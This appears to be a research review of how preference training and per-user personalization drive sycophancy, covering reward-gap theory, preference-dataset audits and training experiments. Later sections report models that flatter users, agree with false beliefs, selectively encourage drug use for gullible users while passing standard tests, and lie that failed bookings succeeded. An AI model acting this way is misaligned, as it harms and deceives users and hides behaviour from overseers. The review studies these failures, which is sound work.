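B can be negative even when agreeing answers win most comparisons. Suppose nine in ten agreeing answers beat a correction 60% of the time, and the tenth is so fawning that it wins only 1% of the time. Agreement then wins about 54% of comparisons, but B is about −0.09, because the formula assigns the fawning answer a very low score to account for its losses. Light training on this reward would slightly reduce agreement.

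Theorem 5 covers choices that don't fit the formula exactly:

reward gap ≥ B(x) − ε / [δ(1 − δ)]

ε is the average error in the fitted probabilities for these pairs, and every probability is at least δ away from 0 and 1. If the fit is off by 2 percentage points on average and every probability lies between 10% and 90%, the reward is guaranteed to favor agreement when B is above 0.22, which corresponds to agreeing answers winning about 56% of the time. Below the threshold, the theorem gives no guarantee. Shapira and colleagues give an example with four answers in which B is 0.32 and the fitted gap is −0.07.

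Such misfits are likely in pooled training. Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025) show in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* that a single reward generally cannot reproduce the choices of a mixed population, even if each person's choices follow the Bradley–Terry formula.

B measures a tendency to side with the person asking, whichever side that person is on. It can be positive both when a user insists that the supplement works and when a user insists that a proven medicine doesn't. Raters may pick the agreeing answer because it seems more supportive, even if they don't hold the belief themselves, or because they share the user's belief. If shared belief matters much, the bias should be strongest when the people who write the prompts also rate the answers. Shapira and colleagues conjecture, but have not tested, that this arrangement, which they call author-coupled, produces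 more sycophantic models than having separate raters. If they are right, personalized training is at greater risk of producing sycophancy, because it often learns from users' ratings of answers to their own prompts, as in PRISM.

### Tests with public reward models

Shapira and colleagues also measured reward gaps in three public reward models, the largest with 7 billion parameters. They used factual questions from an earlier benchmark, which had added either a user's doubtful suggestion ("I think the answer is…") or an objection to the model's first reply ("I don't think that's right. Are you sure?"). For each prompt, they generated 64 answers under an instruction to support the user and 64 under an instruction to be accurate, then had the reward models score all 128.

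The agreeing answers had the higher average reward on roughly 30% to 40% of prompts. The share was similar for all three reward models, and slightly higher for objections than for suggestions. The rewards favored correction on most prompts, but optimization should make a model more sycophantic on the rest.

To check that prediction, the researchers used best-of-N selection, in which a model writes N answers and the system returns the one with the highest reward. Theorem 3 gives the exact effect:

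change in sycophancy = N × Cov(A, U^(N−1))

U is the share of the model's answers that score no higher than the given answer. Increasing N has much the same effect as increasing β. As N grew, the selected answers became more sycophantic on prompts where the reward gap favored agreement, and less sycophantic where it favored correction. The answers used to measure the gap came from a different model, so the measurement did not guarantee this result. In a separate comparison, a model trained with RLHF was more sycophantic than the version it started from.

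The measured gaps may partly reflect style. The instruction to support the user probably made answers warmer and more confident as well as more agreeable, and the researchers did not control for length or sentiment. Some prompts also fit the definition of a false belief poorly, such as one in which the user asks for the model's favorite color and suggests blue. These problems affect the best-of-N test less, because it checks only whether the sign of a gap, whatever its cause, predicts which way answers will move. The test is therefore better evidence for the mathematics than for any estimate of how much people like agreement.

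### Giving each user a separate reward

Mathematically, a user's identity is part of the prompt, so Theorem 1 applies to a personalized reward r(x, y, u) separately for each user, using that user's own reward gap. Pooled training fits the reward to the whole population's choices, so everyone who types the same words gets the same reward gap. Personalization should therefore make true answers rarer for a user whose own reward favors the truth less than the pooled reward does, and more common for a user whose reward favors it more.

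The following example is this report's own, and its numbers are invented. A question has one true answer and one false one, and the starting model gives each half the time. Every user values an answer at 1 point for being true and 1.5 points for agreeing with them. For a user who is mistaken, the true answer scores 1 and the false one 1.5, so the reward gap in favor of truth is −0.5. For a user who is right, the true answer scores 2.5 and the false one 0, so the gap is 2.5. If users choose according to the Bradley–Terry formula and training learns the rewards perfectly, the chance of a true answer is σ(β × gap).

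The three cases differ in what the question reveals and in how much users value agreement:

1. The question hides the user's belief, and 20% of users are mistaken.
2. The question states the user's belief.
3. All users are mistaken and say so, but half of them put no value on agreement.

| Case and user | Pooled, β = 1 | Personalized, β = 1 | Pooled, β = 2 | Personalized, β = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
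| 1: mistaken | 81% | 38% | 95% | 27% |
| 1: correct | 81% | 92% | 95% | 99% |
| 2: mistaken | 38% | 38% | 27% | 27% |
| 2: correct | 92% | 92% | 99% | 99% |
| 3: likes agreement | 55% | 38% | 61% | 27% |
| 3: indifferent to agreement | 55% | 73% | 61% | 88% |

The percentages are the chances that a user gets the true answer.

**Case 1: the question doesn't reveal the user's belief.** All users ask "Does this supplement relieve joint pain?" Users who wrongly believe it does choose the true answer 38% of the time and correct users choose it 92% of the time, so it wins 81% of comparisons overall. Pooled training fits the reward to that one figure. Personalized training can tell the two groups apart, for example because their earlier choices show who believes in supplements. It therefore gives mistaken users the true answer less than half as often as pooled training does.

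Pooling protects the mistaken users because the rewards for agreeing with opposed beliefs offset each other. Agreement adds 1.5 points to the false answer for mistaken users and 1.5 to the true answer for the others, while truth adds 1 point to the true answer for everyone. If the two groups were the same size, agreement would raise the average reward of both answers equally, and they would differ only by the point for truth.

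The cancellation depends on what share of users are mistaken. The pooled reward stops favoring the true answer once that share reaches about 78%. If 90% were mistaken, pooled training at β = 1 would give everyone the true answer only 43% of the time, while personalized training would still give it to the correct minority 92% of the time. So pooling protects people from errors that most others don't share, but it can do harm when a misconception is popular.

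If the question in the example is about values instead, no answer earns a point for truth. Suppose that half the users favor a policy, half oppose it, and agreement is again worth 1.5 points. The two groups' preferences cancel out in pooled training, which leaves the model evenly split, while personalized training makes it side with each user about 82% of the time.

In Case 1, personalization at β = 1 leaves the overall share of true answers at 81%, but mistaken users get fewer of them and correct users get more. At β = 2, it lowers the share from 95% to 85%. Users still like the personalized answers more, with average reward rising from 1.85 to 2.11 at β = 1 and from 2.11 to 2.26 at β = 2. A developer who measured only how much users liked their answers, as many evaluations of personalized training do, would record an improvement at both values of β.

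In Case 1, the average reward gap in favor of truth is 1.9 points. Training on that average would give everyone the true answer 87% of the time, but pooled training gives it 81% of the time. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved in *Distributional Preference Learning* that when the training data omits something that affects raters' choices, such as the rater's identity, the fitted reward ranks answers by Borda count, which is an answer's average chance of beating the alternatives. The pooled figure is lower because these win rates understate strong preferences. A choice can't be more than 100% certain, however much the rater cares.

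Their own example is a chatbot that advises high-school students on college admissions. Most of its users come from well-off families and slightly prefer answers that leave out a grant for low-income students. The few who need the grant care about it a lot, but their choices count no more than anyone else's, so the chatbot learns to mention the grant less. In Case 1, the users with strong preferences are the ones who are correct. The true answer also agrees with them, so the pooled reward undervalues it.

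In the second case, the question states the user's belief. One user writes "I'm sure this supplement works, am I right?" and another writes "I'm sure it doesn't, am I right?" These are different prompts, so the users' choices no longer cancel out. Pooled training can learn a single rule that suits both users, which is to agree with whatever the user has just said. The model doesn't need a user ID to follow this rule. Shapira and colleagues warn about this situation, in which a dataset covers both sides of an issue and still teaches agreement.

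*Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence* reports a similar result from an experiment that personalized models through prompts, without training. When users stated an incorrect belief in a multiple-choice question, personalization made none of the nine models significantly more likely to agree. One model, Mistral Small, agreed less often, 57% of the time instead of 68%. Case 2 would predict these results, although a profile in a prompt works differently from a reward fitted to a user's choices.

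In the third case, users differ in how much they like agreement. Everyone states the same false belief, but half the users would choose the true answer 73% of the time and the other half 38%. Pooled training produces a model that gives everyone the true answer 55% of the time. Compared with that model, personalized training corrects the first group more often and the second group less often, so it reduces sycophancy for users who don't want it and increases it for those who do.

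Siththaranjan and colleagues found the same kind of compromise in real data from two sets of raters, one told to prefer helpful answers and the other harmless ones. They tested reward models on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get harmful answers out of a model. A reward model trained only on the helpfulness choices scored the harmful answer higher on 52% of these prompts, compared with 4% for one trained only on the harmlessness choices and 25% for one trained on both. Training on each set separately therefore made one reward model safer than the combined one and the other less safe.

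How often Case 3 occurs depends on how much people vary in their preference for agreement, which an average doesn't show. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found only a weak overall preference for agreement in three large datasets. That could mean that everyone is nearly indifferent, or that some people love agreement and others dislike it, in which case personalization would matter a lot.

Personalization should also leave a model's conclusions unchanged if users differ only in the style they prefer. A preference for bullet points raises the scores of a true list and a false list by the same amount, so the gap between them doesn't change, as long as the reward model has learned that the preference is for bullet points. If the starting model gives every user the true answer with probability 1, personalization has no false answers to promote. A method may also fail to learn how users differ, for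 instance if the training users are less varied than Kang's condition requires.

### One model for everyone

Case 1 raises the question of what a single model for a mixed population should aim for. Shirali and colleagues argue for the average reward across types of user. They proved that a target stays the same under equally good descriptions of people's choices only if it is a weighted sum of the users' rewards (plus a constant), and weighting each person equally is the natural version. But no method can reliably learn the ranking by average reward from anonymous choices, because populations with different average rewards can produce exactly the same choices.

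Anonymous data cause another problem when a question has three or more possible answers. The Borda count then depends on which other answers raters happened to see. Shirali and colleagues examined 1,519 questions from American opinion surveys and estimated how much each political group liked each response. For 306 of the questions, changing how often the responses appeared in comparisons could change their ranking. Whether pooled training ranks the truth above a popular error may therefore depend partly on which other answers were included in the comparisons.

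Pooled training can also do a poor job of satisfying users' own preferences. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, compare the average satisfaction a model achieves with the best that a single model could achieve if developers knew everyone's tastes. For RLHF and DPO, the best achievable average can, in the worst case, exceed the actual one by a factor that grows exponentially with how sharply people's choices follow their tastes. An alternative called Nash learning from human feedback, which looks for a mix of answers that compares well with any other permitted mix, keeps this worst-case factor as low as possible. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (2026) points out that this guarantee covers the population as a whole but does not extend to subgroups of users.

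These are good arguments for knowing who made each choice, but weaker arguments for giving each user a different answer, because the answer that satisfies a user can be false. Judged by satisfaction, a model with pooled training serves the mistaken users in Case 1 badly when it tells them the truth, and personalized training fixes this by making the model tell more of them what they already believe.

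Shirali and colleagues note that a single model may be preferable where "a broadly accepted notion of truth or safety" matters more than individual tastes. They also suggest a way to use personal data without personalizing the answers. A developer can learn a separate reward for each type of user, average them, relabel the training data with the average, and train one model. In Case 1, this would raise every user's chance of getting a true answer from 81% to 87% at β = 1, and mistaken users would get the same answers as everyone else.

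Even if a model learns users' average preferences perfectly, it can still favor agreement over truth. If every user states the same false belief and values agreement at 1.5 points, the true answer scores 0.5 points lower on average than the one that agrees with them. A model trained on that average gives the true answer 38% of the time, the same rate as a personalized model. Correcting this requires something other than users' preferences, such as the penalty that Shapira and colleagues derive for agreeing with false beliefs.

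## What the preference data reward

Personalized training can learn a user's taste for agreement only if that user's choices reveal one. In large public datasets, researchers find that raters prefer agreeable answers by a small margin on average, and that the margin varies a lot with the dataset and the kind of claim. They know much less about how this preference varies from person to person. Individual raters differ most clearly in the length and format they prefer, but the researchers who measured these preferences could not cleanly separate them from preferences about what an answer concludes.

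### Matching the user's beliefs

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, examined 15,000 pairs of answers from HH-RLHF, a dataset in which Anthropic's crowdworkers chose the more helpful answer in each pair. GPT-4 compared the answers on 23 features, such as which was more truthful, more empathetic or closer to the user's beliefs. The researchers then fitted a logistic regression to see which features predicted the crowdworkers' choices. The regression predicted 71.3% of held-out choices, about as many as a reward model with 52 billion parameters trained on the same data.

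Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors of which answer raters would choose, though not always the best. No single feature changed an answer's chance of being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points. Truthfulness also raised that chance. The regression controlled for truthfulness when estimating the effect of agreement, but it did not show whether raters still favored agreement when the user was wrong.

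In a second experiment, which addressed that question more directly, the researchers collected 266 misconceptions and wrote prompts in which a user states one and asks for a comment. For each, they paired a correction that explained the error with a persuasive answer that endorsed it, and five crowdworkers without internet access judged the pair. The crowdworkers mostly preferred the correction, but less reliably when the misconception was harder to recognize. On the hardest misconceptions, the reward model used to train Anthropic's Claude 2 scored the endorsement higher 45% of the time. Against corrections without an explanation, it scored the endorsement higher 95% of the time.

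These crowdworkers didn't hold the misconceptions themselves, so their mistakes show that a well-written falsehood can fool raters, not that raters like having their own beliefs confirmed. Personalized training, however, often uses feedback from people who hold the belief in question.

The effect on trained models was also mixed. When Sharma and colleagues used the Claude 2 reward model to pick the best of up to 32 answers, the chosen answers repeated users' mistakes less often. But the model repeated users' mistakes more often over the course of the reinforcement learning that produced Claude 2.

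### Checking whether the user was right

In their audit of preference data, Bhattacharjee and colleagues separated agreement with users who are right from agreement with users who are wrong. They sampled up to 50,000 examples from each of three datasets: HH-RLHF, Chatbot Arena (a website where visitors vote between two models' answers) and Community Alignment. They kept the 41,783 interactions in which the user made at least one claim.

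A language model then labeled each claim. "The Earth orbits the Sun" is valid, and the claim that the Great Wall of China is visible from space is invalid. "Turmeric cures arthritis" is unsupported, because it could be tested but lacks solid evidence. "Remote work is more productive" is contested, because experts disagree. Other labels cover partly valid claims, claims based on faith or values, and personal experiences no one else can check. The same model scored how far each answer went towards endorsing the claim. In a validation test, its judgments of whether answers were sycophantic matched the majority of three human labelers on 92% of 299 items.

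The agreeability gap is the share of comparisons in which raters preferred the more agreeable answer, minus the share in which they preferred the less agreeable one. The last column of the table gives the same difference for inappropriate agreement, which counts only failures to challenge a claim that needed correction.

| Dataset | Preferred answer more agreeable | Equally agreeable | Less agreeable | Agreeability gap | Inappropriate-agreement gap |
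|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6% | +2.3% |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6% | +2.0% |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5% | +0.1% |

In many of these comparisons, the two answers were equally agreeable. When they differed, the more agreeable one won about 59% of the time in HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena and 52% in Community Alignment. Gaps in the same direction appeared with two other automated graders.

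Shapira and colleagues showed that training amplifies whatever advantage raters give to agreement with false beliefs, so the last column matters most for their theory. When only one of two answers agreed inappropriately, raters chose it about 58% of the time in HH-RLHF, 55% in Chatbot Arena and 50% in Community Alignment. The figures for HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena suggest that light training on those choices would make a model somewhat more sycophantic, although a win rate is not quite the quantity in their theorem.

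The picture changes again when the comparisons are split by type of claim:

| User's claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid, factual | +14.5% | +14.2% | +4.1% |
| Contested, factual | +9.8% | +7.8% | +1.1% |
| Contested, moral or interpersonal | +14.7% | +19.6% | +3.3% |
| Invalid, moral or interpersonal | +3.4% | +23.4% | −2.3% |

When users made invalid moral claims, Chatbot Arena voters strongly favored the more agreeable answer, while Community Alignment annotators slightly favored the less agreeable one. In the researchers' example of a moral claim, a user whose landlord ignored black mold plans to wreck the landlord's online ratings from several accounts, saying he deserves it.

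Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the reward for agreement depends on the dataset. Ties are the most common result, many of the gaps in favor of agreement occur where the user is right, and the datasets disagree where the user is wrong. If people had a general preference for agreement, raters in every dataset should favor it, even when the user is wrong. The researchers warn that a dataset full of valid claims can reward agreement for good reasons and still train a model to agree with users who are wrong.

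The researchers argue convincingly that human feedback does not always reward flattery, but particular subsets of the data can still reward it strongly. In Chatbot Arena, the gap for invalid moral claims is larger than the gap for valid factual ones. That +23.4% gap would be clearly above zero even if it came from only 100 comparisons, the minimum for inclusion in the researchers' table. Community Alignment's −2.3% is less certain, because even with 1,000 comparisons, chance alone could move such a figure by about 3 points either way.

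Raters also favored agreeable answers more when the user seemed closed to disagreement. In Chatbot Arena, the gap rose from 7.8% for low-stakes claims to 16.3% for high-stakes ones, while in HH-RLHF it fell from 12.5% to 2.9%.

The researchers did not train any models on these choices, so the audit measures what raters rewarded, not how much of it a model would learn. The figures are averages across raters, so they do not show how much the preference for agreement varies from person to person.

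### Why the datasets disagree

The datasets gave raters different instructions. HH-RLHF's crowdworkers acted as users and picked the more helpful reply. Chatbot Arena's visitors voted for whichever answer they liked. Community Alignment's annotators took part in a project about differing values, and Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that they may have judged answers with values more explicitly in mind. The conversations also differed, with more invalid claims in Chatbot Arena than in HH-RLHF and the largest share of users who seemed closed to disagreement. Moral or interpersonal claims appeared in 30% of Community Alignment's examples, compared with 18% in Chatbot Arena and 13% in HH-RLHF.

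Another explanation is that raters can express a preference only if the answers they compare differ. *What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2025) introduces a way to list those differences without deciding beforehand what to look for. The method converts both answers to lists of numbers that represent their meaning, subtracts one list from the other, and trains a small network called a sparse autoencoder to rebuild the difference from a few of 32 features. A language model then describes each feature in words, such as "uses emojis", and a regression estimates how much each feature affects raters' choices between answers of equal length.

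PRISM's answers came from 21 models, and the answers to a prompt differed mainly in style, tone and willingness to engage. In Community Alignment, a single model wrote all four answers to a prompt and was instructed to express diverse values, so the answers differed more in topic and emphasis. This helps explain why 70% of Community Alignment's comparisons were ties on agreeableness, but not why the more agreeable answer won only 52% of the rest.

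Some of Chatbot Arena's +23.4% gap may reflect impatience with refusals rather than a wish for approval. Movva and colleagues found that the strongest preference there was against refusals. Refusing lowered an answer's win rate by 31 percentage points, and voters often chose toxic or sexual content over a refusal. An answer that declines to support a wrongful plan counts as less agreeable than one that endorses it, so a dislike of refusals could widen the gap. The audit's gaps are also raw differences, not adjusted for length or formatting, so other preferences could contribute.

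Shapira and colleagues conjecture that models become more sycophantic when the people who write the prompts also rate the answers. Community Alignment's annotators rated answers to their own prompts, yet the dataset has the smallest gap of the three. Having people rate answers to their own prompts evidently doesn't produce a strong preference for agreement by itself. A fair test would have the people who wrote the prompts and strangers judge the same pairs of answers.

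If a company personalizes a chatbot using its users' everyday ratings, those ratings would probably resemble Chatbot Arena's data more than Community Alignment's, because users would be judging answers to their own questions without being told to consider values.

### How individual raters differ

Community Alignment records who made each choice, and many annotators judged enough answers for Movva and colleagues to estimate their preferences separately. They let the weight of each feature vary between annotators and measured the spread. These five features had the largest spreads:

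| Feature of the answer | Average weight | Spread between annotators |
|---|---|---|
| Prose instead of an itemized list | −0.37 | 0.42 |
| Unstructured prose instead of an outline or letter template | −0.25 | 0.22 |
| Practical suggestions instead of ethical or systemic critique | +0.39 | 0.22 |
| Emphasis on environmental sustainability | −0.28 | 0.22 |
| Cultural or spiritual reflection instead of practical details | −0.26 | 0.21 |

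Weights are in log-odds, so a negative weight means raters tended to choose the other answer. The spread is a standard deviation, and it was 0.07 or 0.08 for the features on which annotators differed least.

Annotators disagreed about lists roughly twice as much as about anything else. Most wanted lists, but the researchers estimate that 18% preferred paragraphs. Of the next four features, one also concerns format and three concern content. Under the model's assumption that weights are normally distributed, about one annotator in ten preferred answers that emphasized sustainability.

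Some of these preferences varied between groups of raters. Age groups differed significantly only on prose versus lists. Raters with different politics differed on five content features: spiritual reflection, sustainability, community relationships, technology-based solutions and food. Raters from different countries differed on a letter-writing format, on sustainability, and on whether an answer promoted traditional, cautious choices that respect authority. These tests show that the groups' weights differed but do not measure by how much.

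Even when political groups prefer different content, they may not disagree about conclusions. Movva and colleagues read the answers that mentioned sustainability and found that many brought it up where it was irrelevant. One advised a user who wanted elegant clothes for a formal event to rent or buy second-hand. An annotator who rejects that answer may care a great deal about the environment but want help with an outfit. The political groups may have differed in their patience with such digressions rather than in their beliefs about the climate.

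Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, looked for stable individual differences in PRISM, using 29,347 responses rated from 1 to 100 by 1,396 participants. They measured twelve features of each response's text and estimated how consistently each participant rewarded them. Participants differed most in the weight they gave to length. The average weight was 0.23 with a spread of 0.17, which implies that about one in eleven preferred shorter answers. Refusal language came next, with a spread of 0.12, followed by coherence, the density of names and numbers, and the use of lists. Participants differed less over phrases of praise or validation, another of the twelve features, than over any of these five.

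Participants' stated preferences give a different impression. Before using any model, they rated how important seven qualities were to them. "Factual and informative" answers scored highest, averaging 89 out of 100. Answers that reflect the participant's own values or culture scored lowest, averaging 54, but these ratings also varied the most, so people do seem to disagree about whether an AI should share their outlook. Chen and colleagues found that stated preferences poorly predicted which measured features participants rewarded, although their software could judge only roughly whether an answer reflected someone's values.

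### Signs of disagreement over substance

The best evidence that PRISM participants wanted different conclusions comes from what a pooled reward model fails to learn. In *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026) trained reward models on 25 random subsets of participants from PRISM and 25 from Community Alignment. Each pair of answers was in 20 of the 25 subsets for its dataset, so the researchers could compare how well models ranked the same pair with and without having trained on it.

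Three kinds of pairs stood out in PRISM:

- The models ranked a pair correctly whether or not they had seen it when the participant had chosen a long, neutral answer that did what the user asked.
- They usually had to see a pair to get it right when the participant had chosen a very short answer, because this broke the rule that longer is better.
- They did only moderately well, even on pairs they had trained on, when the chosen answer took a side on a politically charged topic.

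Verhoeven and colleagues tentatively suggest that users disagreed on the political pairs because each preferred the answer that matched their own stance. If they are right, personalized training could improve predictions of users' choices most on these pairs, and it is also most likely to change the model's conclusions there. The researchers did not check whether each participant had chosen the answer that matched their politics.

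On average, PRISM participants didn't prefer partisan answers. Movva and colleagues found that a neutral tone raised an answer's win rate by about 9 percentage points, that asserting definitive opinions lowered it by 8, and that declining to express any opinion on a controversial topic lowered it by 14. Because these are averages, some participants may still like a definite opinion when they share it.

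Verhoeven and colleagues also measured three kinds of sycophancy directly. Together these had little effect on the reward models' performance, but one of them, accepting the user's framing without question, stood out in both datasets. When only the chosen answer did this, the models ranked the pair much less accurately if they had not trained on it. They had apparently memorized the cases in which a rater preferred this behavior instead of learning a general rule that raters like it. The study does not establish whether the same few people make such choices repeatedly, but if they do, a personalized reward could learn to favor the behavior for them.

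In Community Alignment, the reward models predicted unfamiliar annotators' choices especially badly when those annotators had at most a secondary education. Nearly all of these people had joined in a second round of recruitment. The researchers found no difference in their English or in the topics they discussed, so apparent differences in taste between demographic groups may partly reflect how the dataset's creators recruited annotators.

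### How much of the disagreement is about style

Individual preferences differ most over length and format in both datasets, and differences over content are smaller but real. None of these studies supports a more exact breakdown, such as a percentage for each.

One obstacle is that Chen and colleagues did not label whether responses were correct. Movva and colleagues removed questions with objectively correct answers, such as mathematics and coding problems. Their method also analyzes only the answers, not the user's prompt, so it cannot directly detect when an answer agrees with what the user has just said.

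Raters also mix style with substance. In PRISM, participants judged longer answers to be more factual, while the density of names and numbers made almost no difference. Someone who wants accurate answers may therefore keep choosing long ones. A dislike of refusals is just as hard to classify, because a participant may be objecting to a prim tone or to not getting an answer, and only the second objection concerns substance.

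Researchers could test more directly whether left-leaning and right-leaning raters reward different conclusions by training a separate reward model on each group's ratings and comparing how the two models score the same true and false claims. Neither Movva and colleagues nor Chen and colleagues did this. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained separate reward models on two sets of raters, but those raters had received different instructions, so the results provide little evidence about differences in belief.

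Differences between people, where they exist, are hard to learn from a short history. Chen and colleagues split each PRISM participant's conversations, typically six, in half and estimated the person's preferences from each half. The two sets of estimates were almost unrelated, with an average correlation of 0.02. A pooled model ranked 65.8% of held-out pairs correctly. The most useful personal information, participants' written feedback on their other conversations, raised this by only 0.13 percentage points, and adding demographic facts and experience with AI lowered it by 0.55. A better pooled model without any personal information raised it by 1.11 points.

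Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM-X*, likewise found that training on individual PRISM participants' choices was only marginally better than training on everyone's choices together. If six conversations are too few to measure how much someone likes long answers, they are unlikely to reveal a weaker preference for agreement.

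## Training experiments with simulated users and automated graders

Researchers can assign a simulated user a belief and set how much it rewards agreement, which they can't do with a real person. They can also replace the user with an automated grader that follows written instructions. These experiments show what training does when the reward has a known flaw, but not how often real users' feedback has that flaw.

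The most informative experiment would train one model on choices pooled across users and another on each user's own choices, then ask both models the same factual questions on behalf of users with opposite beliefs. Each of the studies below covers only part of that design.

### What a reward model loses when it learns one user's taste

In their comparison of personalization methods, Dong and colleagues also checked whether personalization damaged a reward model's other abilities. They took a reward model already trained for safety and reasoning, fine-tuned it on a single user's choices, and tested it on RewardBench. Each RewardBench item pairs a better answer with a worse one, such as a correct solution with a faulty one, and the reward model should score the better answer higher.

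Fine-tuning for the simulated users in P-SOUPS and PersonalLLM made the reward models better at predicting the user's choices but worse on RewardBench. Safety and reasoning scores fell by up to 20%, a loss that Dong and colleagues call the "personalization tax". On the Reddit summaries, which real people had judged, prediction accuracy and RewardBench scores both stayed about the same.

The P-SOUPS result is surprising because those users differ only in the tone, length and level of expertise they want, which shouldn't affect how a true answer scores against a false one. The reward models may have learned a cruder rule than the users' actual preferences, such as scoring a short answer above a long one even when only the long one is correct. Fine-tuning on a narrow set of examples may also have erased some of what they had learned earlier. The reported losses are relative to the reward model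 before fine-tuning, so they don't show which explanation is right or whether pooled training on the same data would have caused losses as large.

Whatever the cause, this is a loss of substance, not sycophancy. RewardBench doesn't include the user's beliefs, so the reward model can't favor answers that agree with them. If a language model learned from these rewards, two users might get different answers to the same mathematics problem, but neither answer would be chosen to match what the user hoped for. The researchers did not train a language model in this test, and a reward model's ranking accuracy is a poor guide to what a language model trained with it will write.

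The stable results on the Reddit summaries are only mildly reassuring, because the five annotators usually sided with the majority and gave the reward models few individual preferences to learn. Personalizing to people who disagree more might cause a larger drop in performance.

*Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) reports that models trained to sound warmer gave wrong answers 7.6 percentage points more often on ordinary questions, and 11.0 points more often when the prompt also stated a belief of the user's. Only the extra 3.4 points depend on the user's belief, so most of the increase occurred even when there was no belief to agree with. The warm models were not personalized to individual users, but the result suggests that a user who asks only for a friendlier chatbot may also get a less accurate one.

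Cai and colleagues warn that personal reward models may be easier to exploit than pooled ones because they learn from little feedback, which may also be narrow. They did not measure this risk, but they suggest, among other things, combining each personal reward with a shared safety model.

### Learning which users to please

A model can also learn to treat people differently without a personal reward model. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which had already been through safety training, on the approval of users simulated by other language models. These simulated users gave each conversation positive or negative feedback. The researchers used Kahneman–Tversky optimization, which needs only single answers marked good or bad, then had the updated chatbot talk to more users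 and repeated the process.

In one setting, the chatbot acted as a therapist for simulated users who described a harmful temptation, such as taking drugs. When every user rewarded the model for encouraging them to give in, it learned to do so within a few rounds of training. The researchers then made the setting more realistic by having most users reward sound advice, while a minority, whom they call gameable, still rewarded encouragement. The prompts included a short description of the user's character, which implied that gameable users were gullible or too dependent on the therapist and that the others were independent.

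Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to encourage them, while giving everyone else appropriate advice.

The majority's feedback doesn't discourage the model from harming the minority if the prompt contains a clue to which group a user belongs to. Suppose that 98% of users give +1 to sound advice and −1 to encouragement, and the other 2% do the reverse. A model that gives everyone sound advice scores 0.98 − 0.02 = 0.96 on average, and one that encourages everyone scores −0.96. A model that tells the two groups apart and gives each the answer it rewards scores 1. Pooling feedback from all users fails for the same reason when questions state the user's belief.

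Williams and colleagues also effectively ran a swap test. They gave one trained model two conversations that differed only in the description of the user's character, and it encouraged drug use only with the gameable user. This is a conclusion shift, because a user's gullibility has no bearing on whether drug use is wise. The shift didn't require a user ID or a user embedding. The description didn't have to say that the user was gullible either, because other consistent differences between the two groups of users also worked. In a commercial chatbot, the memory feature could supply such clues.

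In another setting, users asked about politics, and the chatbot could infer their opinions from the wording of their questions. It often agreed with them before training, and afterwards it agreed strongly even with extreme views. All the simulated users rewarded agreement, so the chatbot only needed to learn a general habit of siding with the user.

Standard tests for sycophancy barely detected this behavior. The most harmful models often scored about the same as the starting model, and the difference disappeared when only 2% of users were gameable. Standard tests don't contain the clue that triggers the behavior, so developers who want to know what personalized training has done would have to test the model with the kinds of users it was trained on.

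The remedies the researchers tried could also be misleading. Mixing in safety data, up to 75% of the training examples, improved the models' scores on the standard tests but did little to stop the harmful encouragement. In a third setting, the chatbot had to book travel with a broken tool, and it learned to tell users that their bookings had succeeded. When another language model filtered harmful conversations out of the training data, the chatbot stopped lying and learned to talk users out of booking instead.

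Williams and colleagues designed a small group of their simulated users to reward harmful advice, and chose settings in which they expected problems. The experiment therefore shows that a model can learn to find and exploit such a group during training, but not how many real users would reward harmful advice. The results also held for Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters. In a footnote, the researchers say they would expect worse effects if each user had a separately trained model, but they did not test this.

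### Approval from real users

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, because the update had made the model noticeably more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI finished releasing it on Friday, April 25, changed the model's standing instructions late on Sunday, and began fully restoring the previous version on Monday.

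The update combined several changes, including new ways to use feedback and memory, and each had looked beneficial when tested separately. One added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In its early assessment, OpenAI said that the changes together had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. It said user feedback had probably amplified the shift because it can favor agreeable answers. The company had also seen memory worsen sycophancy in some cases but had no evidence that it did so broadly.

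The account gives no figures for how much each change contributed, so the explanation is an informed judgment rather than an experimental result. It also doesn't describe a personal reward for each user. The episode is therefore evidence about training on approval, but it provides little evidence on whether believers and sceptics began to get opposite answers.

OpenAI's update is stronger evidence about what testing can miss. The small group of users who tried it before release seemed to like it, and the automated tests generally looked good. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no sycophancy test among its release checks and went ahead with the release.

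In its first statement on the withdrawal, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI wrote that with 500 million weekly users "a single default can't capture every preference." This is true of tone, but if OpenAI had fitted each user's ratings separately, other people's ratings would no longer have offset those of a user who rewards agreement with a false belief.

Meta published a more detailed experiment on live feedback in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025). It used the heart emoji that users can attach to the Meta AI chatbot's replies, which they do about 0.1% of the time. The researchers trained a reward model on a million examples to predict these "Love Reactions", then trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama model using that prediction as a reward, alongside rewards for helpfulness and safety.

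The researchers compared three versions with live users, each on at least a million prompts. A small weight on the Love reward increased Love Reactions by 9.7% over the version without it, and a weight three times as large increased them by 28%. The most visible change was a more positive and "bubbly" tone. Scores from the helpfulness reward model fell as the weight rose, while safety scores fell by similar amounts in both versions. When the researchers optimized too heavily for the Love reward, the model began adding farewells such as "Bye! Sending Love!" because people often use the heart to end a conversation warmly.

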